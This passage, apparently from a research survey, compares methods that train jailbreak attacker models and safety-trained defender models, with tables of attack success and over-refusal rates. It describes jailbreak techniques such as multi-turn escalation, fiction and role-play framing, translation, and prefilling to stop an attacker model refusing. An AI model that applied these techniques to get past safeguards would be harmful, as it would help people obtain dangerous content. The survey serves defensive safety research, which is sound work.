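| Defender | WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, Self-RedTeam | WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, ABS | HarmBench attacks succeeded, Self-RedTeam | HarmBench attacks succeeded, ABS | Harmless answered, Self-RedTeam | Harmless answered, ABS |
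|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.5 | 72.1 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 75.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.1 | 70.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

ABS was clearly better on the smallest model. On the 14B model, Self-RedTeam did better on both of these attack sets and on WildGuardTest, while ABS did better on DAN and on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. If interference were the main weakness of self-play, separate adapters should help at every size. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the roles separate without them, or small adapters may be too limited for larger models.

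The paper gives two figures for how many of XSTest's harmless prompts the 7B ABS defender answered, 88.4% in its main table and 91.5% in a later one. The untrained model answered 91.2%, so ABS slightly increased over-refusal if the first figure is right, and didn't increase it if the second is. The first is more likely to be right, because it corresponds to 221 of the 250 prompts, while no whole number of prompts gives 91.5%. The main table also lists 91.5% as the defender's refusal rate on XSTest's harmful prompts, so the number may have been copied into the later table by mistake.

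WildJailbreak attacks on Self-RedTeam succeed much more often here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, who found success rates of 53.9%, 48.9% and 37.2% for the same three sizes. The reason is unclear, since the two papers report similar results on HarmBench. The figures are useful for comparing methods within each paper, but not for comparing defenders across the two papers.

### Attackers against the other method's defenders

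If sharing weights weakens the attacker, an attacker trained with its own adapter should be more dangerous to defenders it did not train against. La Malfa and colleagues tested this by pairing each method's attacker with the other method's defender (*cross-play*) on 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged whether the defender gave substantial help. The ABS attackers succeeded against the Self-RedTeam defenders on 17% of requests with the 3B model and 18% with the 7B model. The Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against the ABS defenders on 6% at both sizes. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 requests.

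La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the Self-RedTeam defender is much more permissive. But the figures come from different attackers as well as different defenders, so the attackers alone could explain the gap. Against the same untrained Qwen models, the ABS attackers succeeded on 35% of requests at 3B and 24% at 7B, while the Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded on 18% and 9%. This roughly two- to threefold difference could account for most of the gap in cross-play.

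The ABS attackers also wrote much longer attacks, averaging 233 and 251 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 59 and 90 for Self-RedTeam, and placed the request in a more elaborate setting. La Malfa and colleagues think that length and variety of wording explain much of the success. This supports the claim that separate adapters produce stronger attackers at these sizes. Testing whether they also produce stronger defenders would require running the ABS attackers against the ABS defenders too. If the attackers again succeeded on 17% or 18% of requests, the two methods' defenders would be equally good at resisting them.

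## What happens when attacker and defender are separate models?

Using separate models allows much stronger attackers, and three recent methods with separate models reportedly produce defenders that resist single-message attacks better than Self-RedTeam's. But all of these defenders were trained on single messages, and the attacks tend to become less varied as the attackers train.

The adapters that La Malfa and colleagues tried stop the two roles from overwriting each other, but both still start from the same model. Two complete models can also differ in size and starting point, such as when a large attacker trains a small defender or the attacker starts from a model that never refuses.

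### Training an attacker for conversations

Feng et al. and Bullwinkel et al. both train multi-turn attackers with reinforcement learning. Feng et al.'s attacker, SEMA, is open-loop, and its reward depends only on the last reply. Bullwinkel et al.'s method, AdvGRPO, trains a closed-loop attacker and rewards it after each reply until the attack succeeds.

The two methods score a reply in almost the same way:

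$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\;\text{alignment} \times (\text{harm} + \text{detail})$$

All three terms lie between 0 and 1. Alignment measures how well the reply answers the original objective, and it multiplies the rest because conversations tend to drift. An attack that starts with a question about how to break into a computer may end with a long, detailed discussion of the ethics of hacking. If that discussion has an alignment of 0.1, a harm of 0 and a detail of 0.9, it scores only 0.045.

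Feng and colleagues tested simpler rewards. Without the alignment term, the average attack success rate on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions about topics such as writing algorithms, so the defender never refused and no attack succeeded.

Most chatbots refuse to write jailbreaks, and an attacker that always refuses never earns a reward to learn from. Feng and colleagues start the attacker's reply with the number that opens a list, so the model continues the list instead of refusing. They then train it on the attack scripts it writes this way until it no longer needs the number. Without this stage, an attacker based on Llama-3.2-3B kept refusing and learned nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker on single messages first, then continue with conversations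 of up to three turns.

Longer scripts helped SEMA only up to a point. Feng and colleagues trained a small attacker, Qwen2.5-3B, with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten turns. The attacker did best with a limit of seven turns and worse with ten, perhaps because a model of this size cannot write a good ten-turn script.

### Which message deserves the credit?

When an attack succeeds after several turns, the training method needs a rule for choosing which messages to reinforce. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

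Both methods use the update described in the first section. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others have about −0.6 each. These match the advantages in the earlier example, where one attempt earned 1 and three earned 0, because the calculation removes differences in the average and spread of the rewards.

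In SEMA, each of the four attempts is a whole script, so every message in the best script gets an advantage of 1.7, including any that contributed nothing. Such messages are probably common. When He and colleagues deleted single turns from successful attacks, the attack still succeeded about half the time.

AdvGRPO gives each message its own advantage, based on the defender's reply to it. If, for simplicity, the four rewards come from one conversation in which only the last message worked, that message gets an advantage of 1.7 and the three before it get −0.6 each. This is reasonable if the defender refused the first three, but not if they helped the fourth succeed. In the detective-novel example, the second message drew a refusal that narrowed the suspects to two, and the third message depended on that narrowing. AdvGRPO would discourage the second message even though it made the attack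 possible.

Bullwinkel and colleagues partly correct for this with another reward, at half the weight, for the quality of the attacker's own messages. In a conversation, the judge scores the messages as a series, including how well they escalate, so a gradual opening can earn some reward even when the reply to it is harmless. They also compute the advantages for each reward separately before adding them. If attack scores ranged from 0 to 1 and message scores only from 0.8 to 0.9, adding the scores first would leave the message scores with almost no influence.

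### How strong are the trained attackers?

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their attackers against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 200 HarmBench objectives. The table gives the percentage of objectives reached.

| Attacker | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGRPO | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 33.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusals removed | 25.5 | 55.0 |
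| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvGRPO | 79.5 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | 6.5 | 11.5 |

Training more than doubled the single-message success rate of both Qwen2.5 models. It had an even larger effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers. This model started at 0.5% because its reasoning often identified the task as an attack and led it to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a reward for short, committed reasoning, and the model's single-message success rate rose to 71.0%.

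Models stripped of their safety training attacked poorly. GPT-4o had the lowest single-message score in the table, although it is probably far larger than the others, and it reached only 35.5% when instructed to follow the Crescendo attack. A model's willingness to discuss harmful subjects evidently doesn't give it the skill to persuade another model to discuss them. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary but not sufficient for a good attacker. It may not be necessary for Qwen2.5-14B, whose ordinary version did slightly better than the one without refusals.

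As with AutoAdv, the rise from 79.5% to 91.0% does not measure how much the 14B attacker gained from conversation itself, because the five-turn attacker could draw up to five replies. It had also trained for longer, since it started from the finished single-message attacker. In SEMA's tests against GPT-4.1-mini, going from one script to five raised the share of HarmBench objectives reached from 79.8% to 96.8%, so five single messages from the AdvGRPO attacker might have matched the five-turn result.

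GPT-4.1 was the defender that the attacker trained against, the judge that set the rewards, and the defender in the main test. A separate classifier judged the final results, so the attacker's high score does not come from exploiting flaws in the judge that set its rewards. But the attacker may have learned to exploit weaknesses particular to GPT-4.1.

Tests on three small open models that the attacker had never faced suggest that most of its skill transfers. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench objectives that 14B attackers reached.

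| Defender | AdvGRPO, one message | AdvGRPO, several turns | SEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 67.5 | 82.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 88.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.5 | 86.0 | 75.5 |

The single-message attacker scored 11 to 19 points lower than it did against GPT-4.1, and the conversational attacker scored 2.5 to 9 points lower. The conversational attacker may have lost less because it can read an unfamiliar defender's replies and adjust.

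Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly suggest that AdvGRPO leads SEMA because a scripted attacker overfits to its training objectives, while one that reads replies stays flexible. On AdvBench, which supplied both attackers' training objectives, SEMA did better against two of the three models. On HarmBench, which was new to both, AdvGRPO did better every time. Another possible explanation is that Feng and colleagues trained SEMA against small Llama models, which are weaker opponents than GPT-4.1. They also trained SEMA on 80% of AdvBench, so the quarter that Bullwinkel and colleagues kept for testing must have included objectives SEMA had already seen.

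An attacker can be strong without reading the defender's replies. SEMA, which was trained to attack but doesn't read replies, had a 79.8% success rate against GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 47.8% for Crescendo and 44.7% for X-Teaming, which read replies but weren't trained as attackers. SEMA was weaker against gpt-oss-20b, and its measured success rate there depended heavily on the judge. One classifier counted 39.0% of its attacks on HarmBench objectives as successful, and another counted 15.1%.

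### Learning from comparisons

An attacker this strong is useful for training a defender, if the defender can learn from it without becoming useless to ordinary users. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method that trains the attacker and defender at the same time. The attacker rewrites a plain request in two ways, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge then compares the results in pairs and picks a winner instead of scoring them. The researchers prefer this because language models compare two answers more reliably than they rate one on a scale.

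If the original request is harmful, the defender's better answer is the one that steers more helpfully towards something safe. If the request is harmless, it is the one that complies more fully. Let *r*_w be the winning reply to message *p* and *r*_l the losing one. The defender learns by reducing

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_D(r_w \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(r_w \mid p)} - \log\frac{\pi_D(r_l \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(r_l \mid p)}\right]\right),$$

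where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction shows how much likelier a reply has become since training began. At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner becomes twice as likely and the loser half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63 with the paper's β of 0.1. This method is called direct preference optimisation, and it needs no numerical reward.

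The attacker learns in the same way. Paulus and colleagues point out that an attacker rewarded for every bad answer could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which neither complies nor refuses properly. In AdvGame, the attacker therefore wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless request only if the defender deflects it. This means it has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. Because the attacker's goal is not simply the reverse of the defender's, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the safety theorem of Liu and colleagues does not cover it.

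### Teaching the attacker first

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker on examples before it faced the defender. They started with harmful requests that other researchers had disguised in 20 ways, such as role-play, appeals to authority and translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote reasoning that might lead from each plain request to its disguised version, and the attacker learned to imitate both the reasoning and the disguised request.

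After this, the two models take turns training, each for 15 updates while the other stays frozen. The attacker receives a plain request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it once. The defender sees only the rewritten message and answers once. The defender's reward depends on whether its answer is harmful and whether it refused appropriately, much as in Self-RedTeam. During training the attacker began to combine disguises it had learned separately, for instance by turning a request into a role-play and then translating it into French.

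Wen and colleagues also strengthen the previous section's theorem, which allowed some unsafe replies, by requiring the defender to give its best possible reply to every message, including those the attacker never sends. Game theorists call this a *subgame perfect* equilibrium. In the earlier example, where one reply in ten was unsafe, the defender could raise its average score from 0.35 to 0.5 by dropping that reply, so the stricter requirement rules it out. This excludes unsafe replies in theory, but the proof assumes a perfect judge and a defender that has found its best reply to every message.

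### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge may fail to recognise new kinds of answers as the attacker and defender change. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge too. The three models take turns learning, and the judge trains on new exchanges that a panel of other models has labelled by majority vote.

The judge gives the defender −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal, and +1 for a safe reply with useful guidance, which rewards it for doing more than refusing. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks from JailbreakBench, a public test set, fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on a Qwen3-14B defender, and the defender's scores on reasoning tests hardly changed. Tan and colleagues did not report how often it refused harmless requests.

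Training raised the 14B judge's accuracy from 97.0% to 98.2% and the 8B judge's from 54.9% to 64.3%. The 8B judge therefore still misjudged more than a third of replies, and those mistakes went into the rewards of both the attacker and the defender. Tan and colleagues never compared the trained judge with a frozen one, so it is unclear whether training the judge made the defender safer.

### Which defender is safest?

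AdvGRPO also trains a defender, switching between attacker and defender every ten updates. Half of the defender's training requests are harmful ones that the attacker has disguised. The other half are harmless, and for these the defender's reward is higher when its answers are relevant and detailed.

Three of the papers trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender and used the same four collections of single-message attacks. The first four columns of the table show attack success rates, and the last two show the percentage of harmless prompts answered. WJB stands for WildJailbreak.

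| Defender, by who measured it | HarmBench | WJB | DAN | WildGuardTest | WJB harmless | XSTest harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paulus and colleagues* | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| *Bullwinkel and colleagues* | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
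| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |
| *Wen and colleagues* | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 36.3 | 70.1 | 32.7 | 36.5 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 25.5 | 98.0 | 90.4 |
| MAGIC | 5.5 | 19.8 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

The untrained model is the same in all three groups, yet its results differ by as much as 17 points because the papers used different judges and settings. This matters for AdvGRPO because Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures from Paulus and colleagues and listed them alongside their own measurements.

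In that comparison, almost all of AdvGRPO's apparent advantage on harmless XSTest prompts comes from how the two groups measured refusals. AdvGRPO answered 95.6% or 93.6% of the prompts and AdvGame answered 81.2%, but the untrained model answered only 82.4% when Paulus and colleagues tested it. Training therefore lowered AdvGame's score by 1.2 points and AdvGRPO's by 0 or 2.0 points.

AdvGame's lead on attacks is better supported. Relative to each method's starting point, AdvGame cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 88%, AdvGRPO with the larger attacker by 75%, and MAGIC by 72%. On DAN, the reductions were 72% for AdvGame, 39% for AdvGRPO and 87% for MAGIC. AdvGame and MAGIC had an advantage on WildJailbreak because their harmful training requests came from the same collection, while AdvGRPO's came from AdvBench, but this doesn't explain AdvGRPO's weak result on DAN.

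AdvGRPO with the larger attacker also had the largest drop on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, about ten points. Its harmless training requests went straight to the defender, undisguised. In AdvGame and MAGIC, the attacker disguises harmless requests too, so the defender is trained to distinguish a suspicious style from a harmful purpose.

The results can change with the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the defender answered only 69.9% of the harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. MAGIC cut the attack success rate on the same model from 65.9% to 14.7%, and its defender still answered 96.8% of the harmless prompts.

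These attacks all use fixed messages, and attackers that adapt their messages to the defender succeeded more often. PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of HarmBench objectives against the Qwen defender from AdvGame, down from 45.0% before training. Against the MAGIC defender, it succeeded on 25.3%, down from 44.4%, though the two papers set PAIR up differently. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 54.7% of objectives against the MAGIC defender, about ten times the success rate of the fixed HarmBench attacks.

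### Does a weak attacker produce a weak defender?

If the attacks are so weak that every answer is safe, all the advantages are zero and the defender learns nothing about safety. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a defender soon dominates an attacker that starts untrained, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. They therefore train the attacker first.

Their experiments weakly support this explanation. The defender trained against the 14B attacker was safer on all four attack collections than the one trained against the 7B attacker. It also refused more harmless prompts, so part of the gain may come from extra caution. They trained each defender only once.

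They also removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version three times. The table gives average attack success rates, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WJB | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| Rewards added before computing advantages | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
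| Models switch after every update | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |

The full method has the best average everywhere, but three runs are too few to establish differences of this size. On WildJailbreak, the full method leads the version with an untrained attacker by ten points, which is less than the spread among that version's runs. The spread may be the more useful finding, since a developer who trains a defender only once could get a bad run.

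Paulus and colleagues kept AdvGame's attacker from improving, so that it learned only to write in the right format. WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded 16.6% of the time, up from 8.5%. Two other changes raised the rate more. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers singly instead of comparing them, and to 49.5% when the training examples came from the newest versions of the two models rather than from running averages of recent versions, which change more smoothly. Much of AdvGame's advantage over earlier methods therefore seems to come from how it learns, and less from an attacker that adapts.

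In MAGIC, weaker attackers produced defenders that were safer but refused too much. Wen and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B defender in four ways, with these results in per cent.

| Attacker during training | WJB attacks succeeded | WJB harmless answered | XSTest harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain requests only | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Taught, then frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
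| Not taught, but trained in the game | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Taught and trained in the game | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

The full method let through the most attacks and had the best balance on harmless prompts. A skilled attacker writes harmless requests that look like attacks, and a defender trained on many of them may learn not to refuse on style alone. Training against a weak attacker can therefore produce a defender that is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as one that simply complies with harmful requests. When the defender can't tell them apart, the training rewards may determine whether it errs towards refusing or complying.

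An attacker that is strong against another model can lose its advantage against the defender it trained with. MAGIC's trained attacker succeeded on 58.0% of requests against the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against the defender it had trained with, it succeeded on 9.0%, compared with 10.5% for the untrained attacker. The defender had learned to handle the trained attacker's attacks.

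### Why do the attacks become so similar?

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker came to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The update encourages this. Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts at an objective, four framed as fiction that score 0.8 each and four framed as a documentary that score 0.6 each. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so each fiction attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each documentary attempt gets −1. The documentary attempts worked nearly as well, but they get the same advantage as if they had scored 0. In the next round more of the attempts use fiction, and once all of them do, there is no other approach to compare it with.

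A narrow attacker trains the defender against only one sort of attack. The attacker's success rate doesn't reveal this problem, because it can still be high. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrow training is why AdvGRPO's defender did poorly on DAN.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies to keep the attacker's wording less predictable. The first adds a reward for unpredictable wording. It produced more varied phrasing and some new settings, such as screenplays and training courses, but the attacker still put every request in a fictional or professional frame, and its success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The second adjusts how strongly each word counts in the training update, and it had almost no effect. Both remedies act on single words, but the attacker lacks variety in its strategies. The researchers suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones.

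TriPlay-RL does something close to this by penalising attacks that resemble earlier successful ones in wording or meaning. Tan and colleagues tested the effects of this penalty and of letting the defender and judge keep learning. Their variety score is 1 minus the average similarity between attacks. The last two columns give attack success rates in per cent against a weakly defended model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, and a better defended one, Llama-3.1-8B.

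| Defender and judge keep learning | Penalty for similarity | Variety | Against Nemotron-Nano | Against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

With neither the penalty nor a changing defender, the attacker repeated practically the same message every time. It almost always beat the weak model and almost never the stronger one. A changing defender increased the variety of attacks much more than the penalty did, presumably because a trick stops earning rewards once the defender has learned to resist it. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in Self-RedTeam. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their two remedies against a fixed defender, GPT-4.1. They might have seen more variety against a defender that was learning, although they report that co-training narrowed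 the attacks too.

### Conversations in name only

Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as a "multi-turn" framework, but during training the attacker writes one message and the defender gives one reply. The training repeats over many rounds, and each model adapts to the other. Wen and colleagues argue that the method would extend naturally to conversations because neither model needs access to the other's reasoning.

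Their only multi-turn test used X-Teaming, with up to three turns and ten plans for each of 158 objectives. At least one plan succeeded on 94.9% of objectives before training and on 85.4% afterwards. The success rate per plan fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. On fixed single messages from HarmBench, the same training cut the attack success rate from 36.3% to 5.5%. The two tests differ in more than the number of turns, but this defender remained easy to break in conversation.

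AdvGame and TriPlay-RL also train on one message and one reply. AdvGRPO can train on conversations, and its best attacker was trained that way, but Bullwinkel and colleagues label every defender they report as single-turn. Those defenders were trained and tested only against single messages. The reported results don't include a test of any defender against the conversational attacker that achieved 91.0% of objectives against GPT-4.1.

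## What happens when the defender is trained on whole conversations?

Training on whole conversations makes a defender considerably harder to break in conversation, but the protection is much weaker against some attacks that weren't in the training data. The most resistant defenders also tend to refuse many more harmless requests. Training on single messages helps too, but not enough. In *DACE* (2026), a defender co-trained on single messages became safer against a multi-turn attack it had never faced, but the attack still often succeeded.

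A defender trained on whole conversations has to learn more than which requests to refuse. In the detective-novel example, the chatbot would have to notice that questions about the guests were turning into a search for the murderer, and decide whether to stop at the second message or the third. Once it had revealed that only two suspects were left, it would have to avoid revealing more. It would also have to keep helping a reader who asks about the guests because she has lost track of the characters.

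### Attack conversations with safe endings

The simplest method is to collect successful attacks, replace the harmful replies with refusals, and train the defender to imitate the result. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) built a dataset called XGuard-Train this way. In its attack, also called X-Teaming, one model writes varied plans, each with a persona, a setting and a route from a neutral topic to the objective. Another model holds the conversation, and a third scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, the attack rewrites its latest message. XGuard-Train contains about 30,000 conversations, averaging 5.1 turns, generated from 10,000 harmful requests.

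They trained two models on 14,000 of these conversations mixed with general chat data. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the chat data alone, and on the chat data mixed with SafeMTData, a smaller collection from the ActorAttack team. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, except for the last column, which gives the error rate on XSTest. That rate appears to count both refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones.

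| Defender | Safety data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | XSTest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 80.5 | 44.0 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeMTData | 49.1 | 8.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 18.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79.2 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeMTData | 77.4 | 8.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XGuard-Train | 40.9 | 18.2 | 27.8 |

Each dataset worked best against the attack that had produced it. On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeMTData barely affected X-Teaming, and XGuard-Train barely affected ActorAttack. The paper's claim of a 28.3% improvement over SafeMTData hides this pattern because it compares averages over the two attacks (20.8% against 29.0% on the Llama model). XGuard-Train also did little for safety in single messages. The success rate of adversarial prompts from WildGuardTest fell from 25.8% to 23.7% on the Llama model and rose slightly on the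 Qwen model.

The X-Teaming figures for the Llama model seem to come from the attack's standard budget of ten plans per objective and up to seven turns. With 50 plans and up to ten turns, X-Teaming succeeded 52.2% of the time against the XGuard-Train defender. This larger budget allows longer conversations than most in training, but also five times as many plans, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

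Rahman and colleagues separately varied the turn limit in attacks on another model, Llama-3-8B trained on SafeMTData, whose conversations also average about five turns. X-Teaming succeeded on 19.5% of objectives with a limit of two turns, 92.7% with eight and 87.8% with ten. The percentages fit a set of 41 objectives, so the drop from eight turns to ten is only two objectives and means little. The experiment didn't include a defender without multi-turn training, and extra turns help attacks on those too, so the large rise from two turns to eight might not show that this defender copes badly with conversations longer than its training examples.

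Another weakness of imitation is that the replies in a recorded conversation come from whichever model the attacker was talking to. After training, the defender has to continue from its own replies, which may be quite different. And because the dataset replaces harmful replies with refusals, the defender gets little practice at recovering after giving a harmful reply.

### Scoring a reply by how the conversation ends

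*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the defender on its own conversations with a live attacker. The attacker reasons privately before each message and reads every reply. In each of three rounds, it pursues 600 objectives for up to five turns each, and the defender also trains on 1,000 harmless prompts.

When the defender gives a harmful reply, the researchers produce a safer alternative. They then continue the conversation to its end from each reply, and a reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness. An early reply can therefore get a low score because of what it led to, even if it looked harmless at the time.

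Let *r* and *r′* be the two replies, *R* and *R′* the scores of their endings, and *h* and *p* the history and latest message, as before. The defender learns by reducing

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r \mid h,p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r \mid h,p)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r' \mid h,p)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r' \mid h,p)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2,$$

where η sets the size of the change. Suppose that the endings score 0.9 and 0.2 and that η is 1. The loss reaches zero when the bracket equals 0.7, which means that *r* has become about twice as likely relative to *r′* as it was before the update. Direct preference optimisation would use only the fact that *r* won. This loss also takes account of the margin, so a reply that leads to a slightly worse ending loses only a little probability.

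Guo and colleagues tested two 2023 models and compared the method with MART, which trains on single messages. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded when they came from the final MTSA attacker, the fixed conversations in the CoSafe collection, and single messages from BeaverTails. The last column gives the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the models refused.

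| Defender | Training | MTSA attacker | CoSafe | BeaverTails | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 74.5 | 41.2 | 24.5 | 28.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | MART | 48.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | MTSA | 23.5 | 18.8 | 11.5 | 23.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 50.5 | 39.4 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | MART | 36.5 | 22.8 | 15.0 | 27.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | MTSA | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.4 | 25.2 |

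The first column favours MTSA because its defenders had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. But MTSA also did better on CoSafe, which neither method used as its attacker. On Zephyr, it cut the success rates of two unfamiliar multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack (from 43.5% to 12.5%) and Red Queen (from 57.5% to 19.5%). These results are better evidence of general protection than XGuard-Train offers, though the models are old and Guo and colleagues didn't test them against X-Teaming.

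The effect on harmless requests is unclear. The paper's table reports that both defenders refused fewer of them after training, but its text reports a 5.62% increase in needless refusals. The researchers didn't test the trained defenders in conversations of more than five turns. Their attacker would not have been much use in longer tests, because its attacks became less harmful after the third turn and were weakest at the eighth.

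### Rewarding only the last reply

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the defender state what the user seems to want, then write "comply" or "refuse", before each reply. They adopted this format because safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, so a model that starts by agreeing will often go on to give a harmful answer.

They take attacks from five existing methods, including SEMA and Crescendo, and mix them in equal parts with harmless conversations of similar length and style. They know which conversations are attacks, so they don't need a judge. The defender gets a reward of 1 if its last decision is correct and it then writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. In a second version, a judge scores the last reply, and the defender can also redirect the user to something safe.

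The attacker is open-loop, meaning it follows a script of up to seven turns regardless of how the defender responds. The defender writes a new reply at every turn. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers remain an open problem.

They used several methods to train models on the same conversations, which makes this the best available comparison of training methods. For each model, the table gives the average attack success rate over five sets of conversations, the success rate of attacks written by people, and the share of requests refused in XSB, a collection of safe requests that look unsafe. All figures are percentages.

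| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, all | Llama-3.1-8B, human | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Qwen3-8B, all | Qwen3-8B, human | Qwen3-8B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 62.0 | 30.0 | 53.9 | 77.7 | 15.6 |
| Imitating safe replies | 24.1 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 40.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 30.6 | 53.3 | 34.4 | 19.8 | 46.4 | 39.4 |
| MTSA | 30.8 | 52.9 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 29.1 | 53.5 |
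| ShallowDefend, rule | 9.6 | 41.5 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 56.8 |
| ShallowDefend, judge | 7.1 | 28.9 | 50.0 | 12.4 | 36.9 | 42.6 |

ShallowDefend had the lowest attack success rates on both models, but its defenders also refused more harmless requests, and Ma and colleagues understate this drawback when they call it modest. With the rule-based reward, both defenders refused more than half of the harmless XSB requests. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests doubled on the Llama model, from 10.0% to 20.4%, and more than tripled on the Qwen model, from 7.2% to 26.4%.

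The human attacks are the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks that Li and colleagues collected, so they are new to these defenders. They are scripts that red-teamers wrote for other models, but between a quarter and two-fifths of them still worked on the defenders trained with the rule. A person who read the defenders' replies and adapted would probably succeed more often.

The other methods may be stronger than the table suggests. On Qwen3-8B, direct preference optimisation and MTSA had almost no effect at their published settings. After Ma and colleagues changed the settings, both methods cut the average attack success rate by more than 60%. On the Llama model they kept the published settings, and both methods cut the rate by only about a quarter. The comparison also leaves out MTSA's live attacker, because every method had to learn from the same scripts.

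Some of ShallowDefend's benefit comes from its written instructions. The instructions alone, without training, reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 53.9% to 28.2%. The written decision seems to matter more than the assessment before it. When the researchers trained the Llama model without the decision, the human attacks succeeded more often than against the untrained model.

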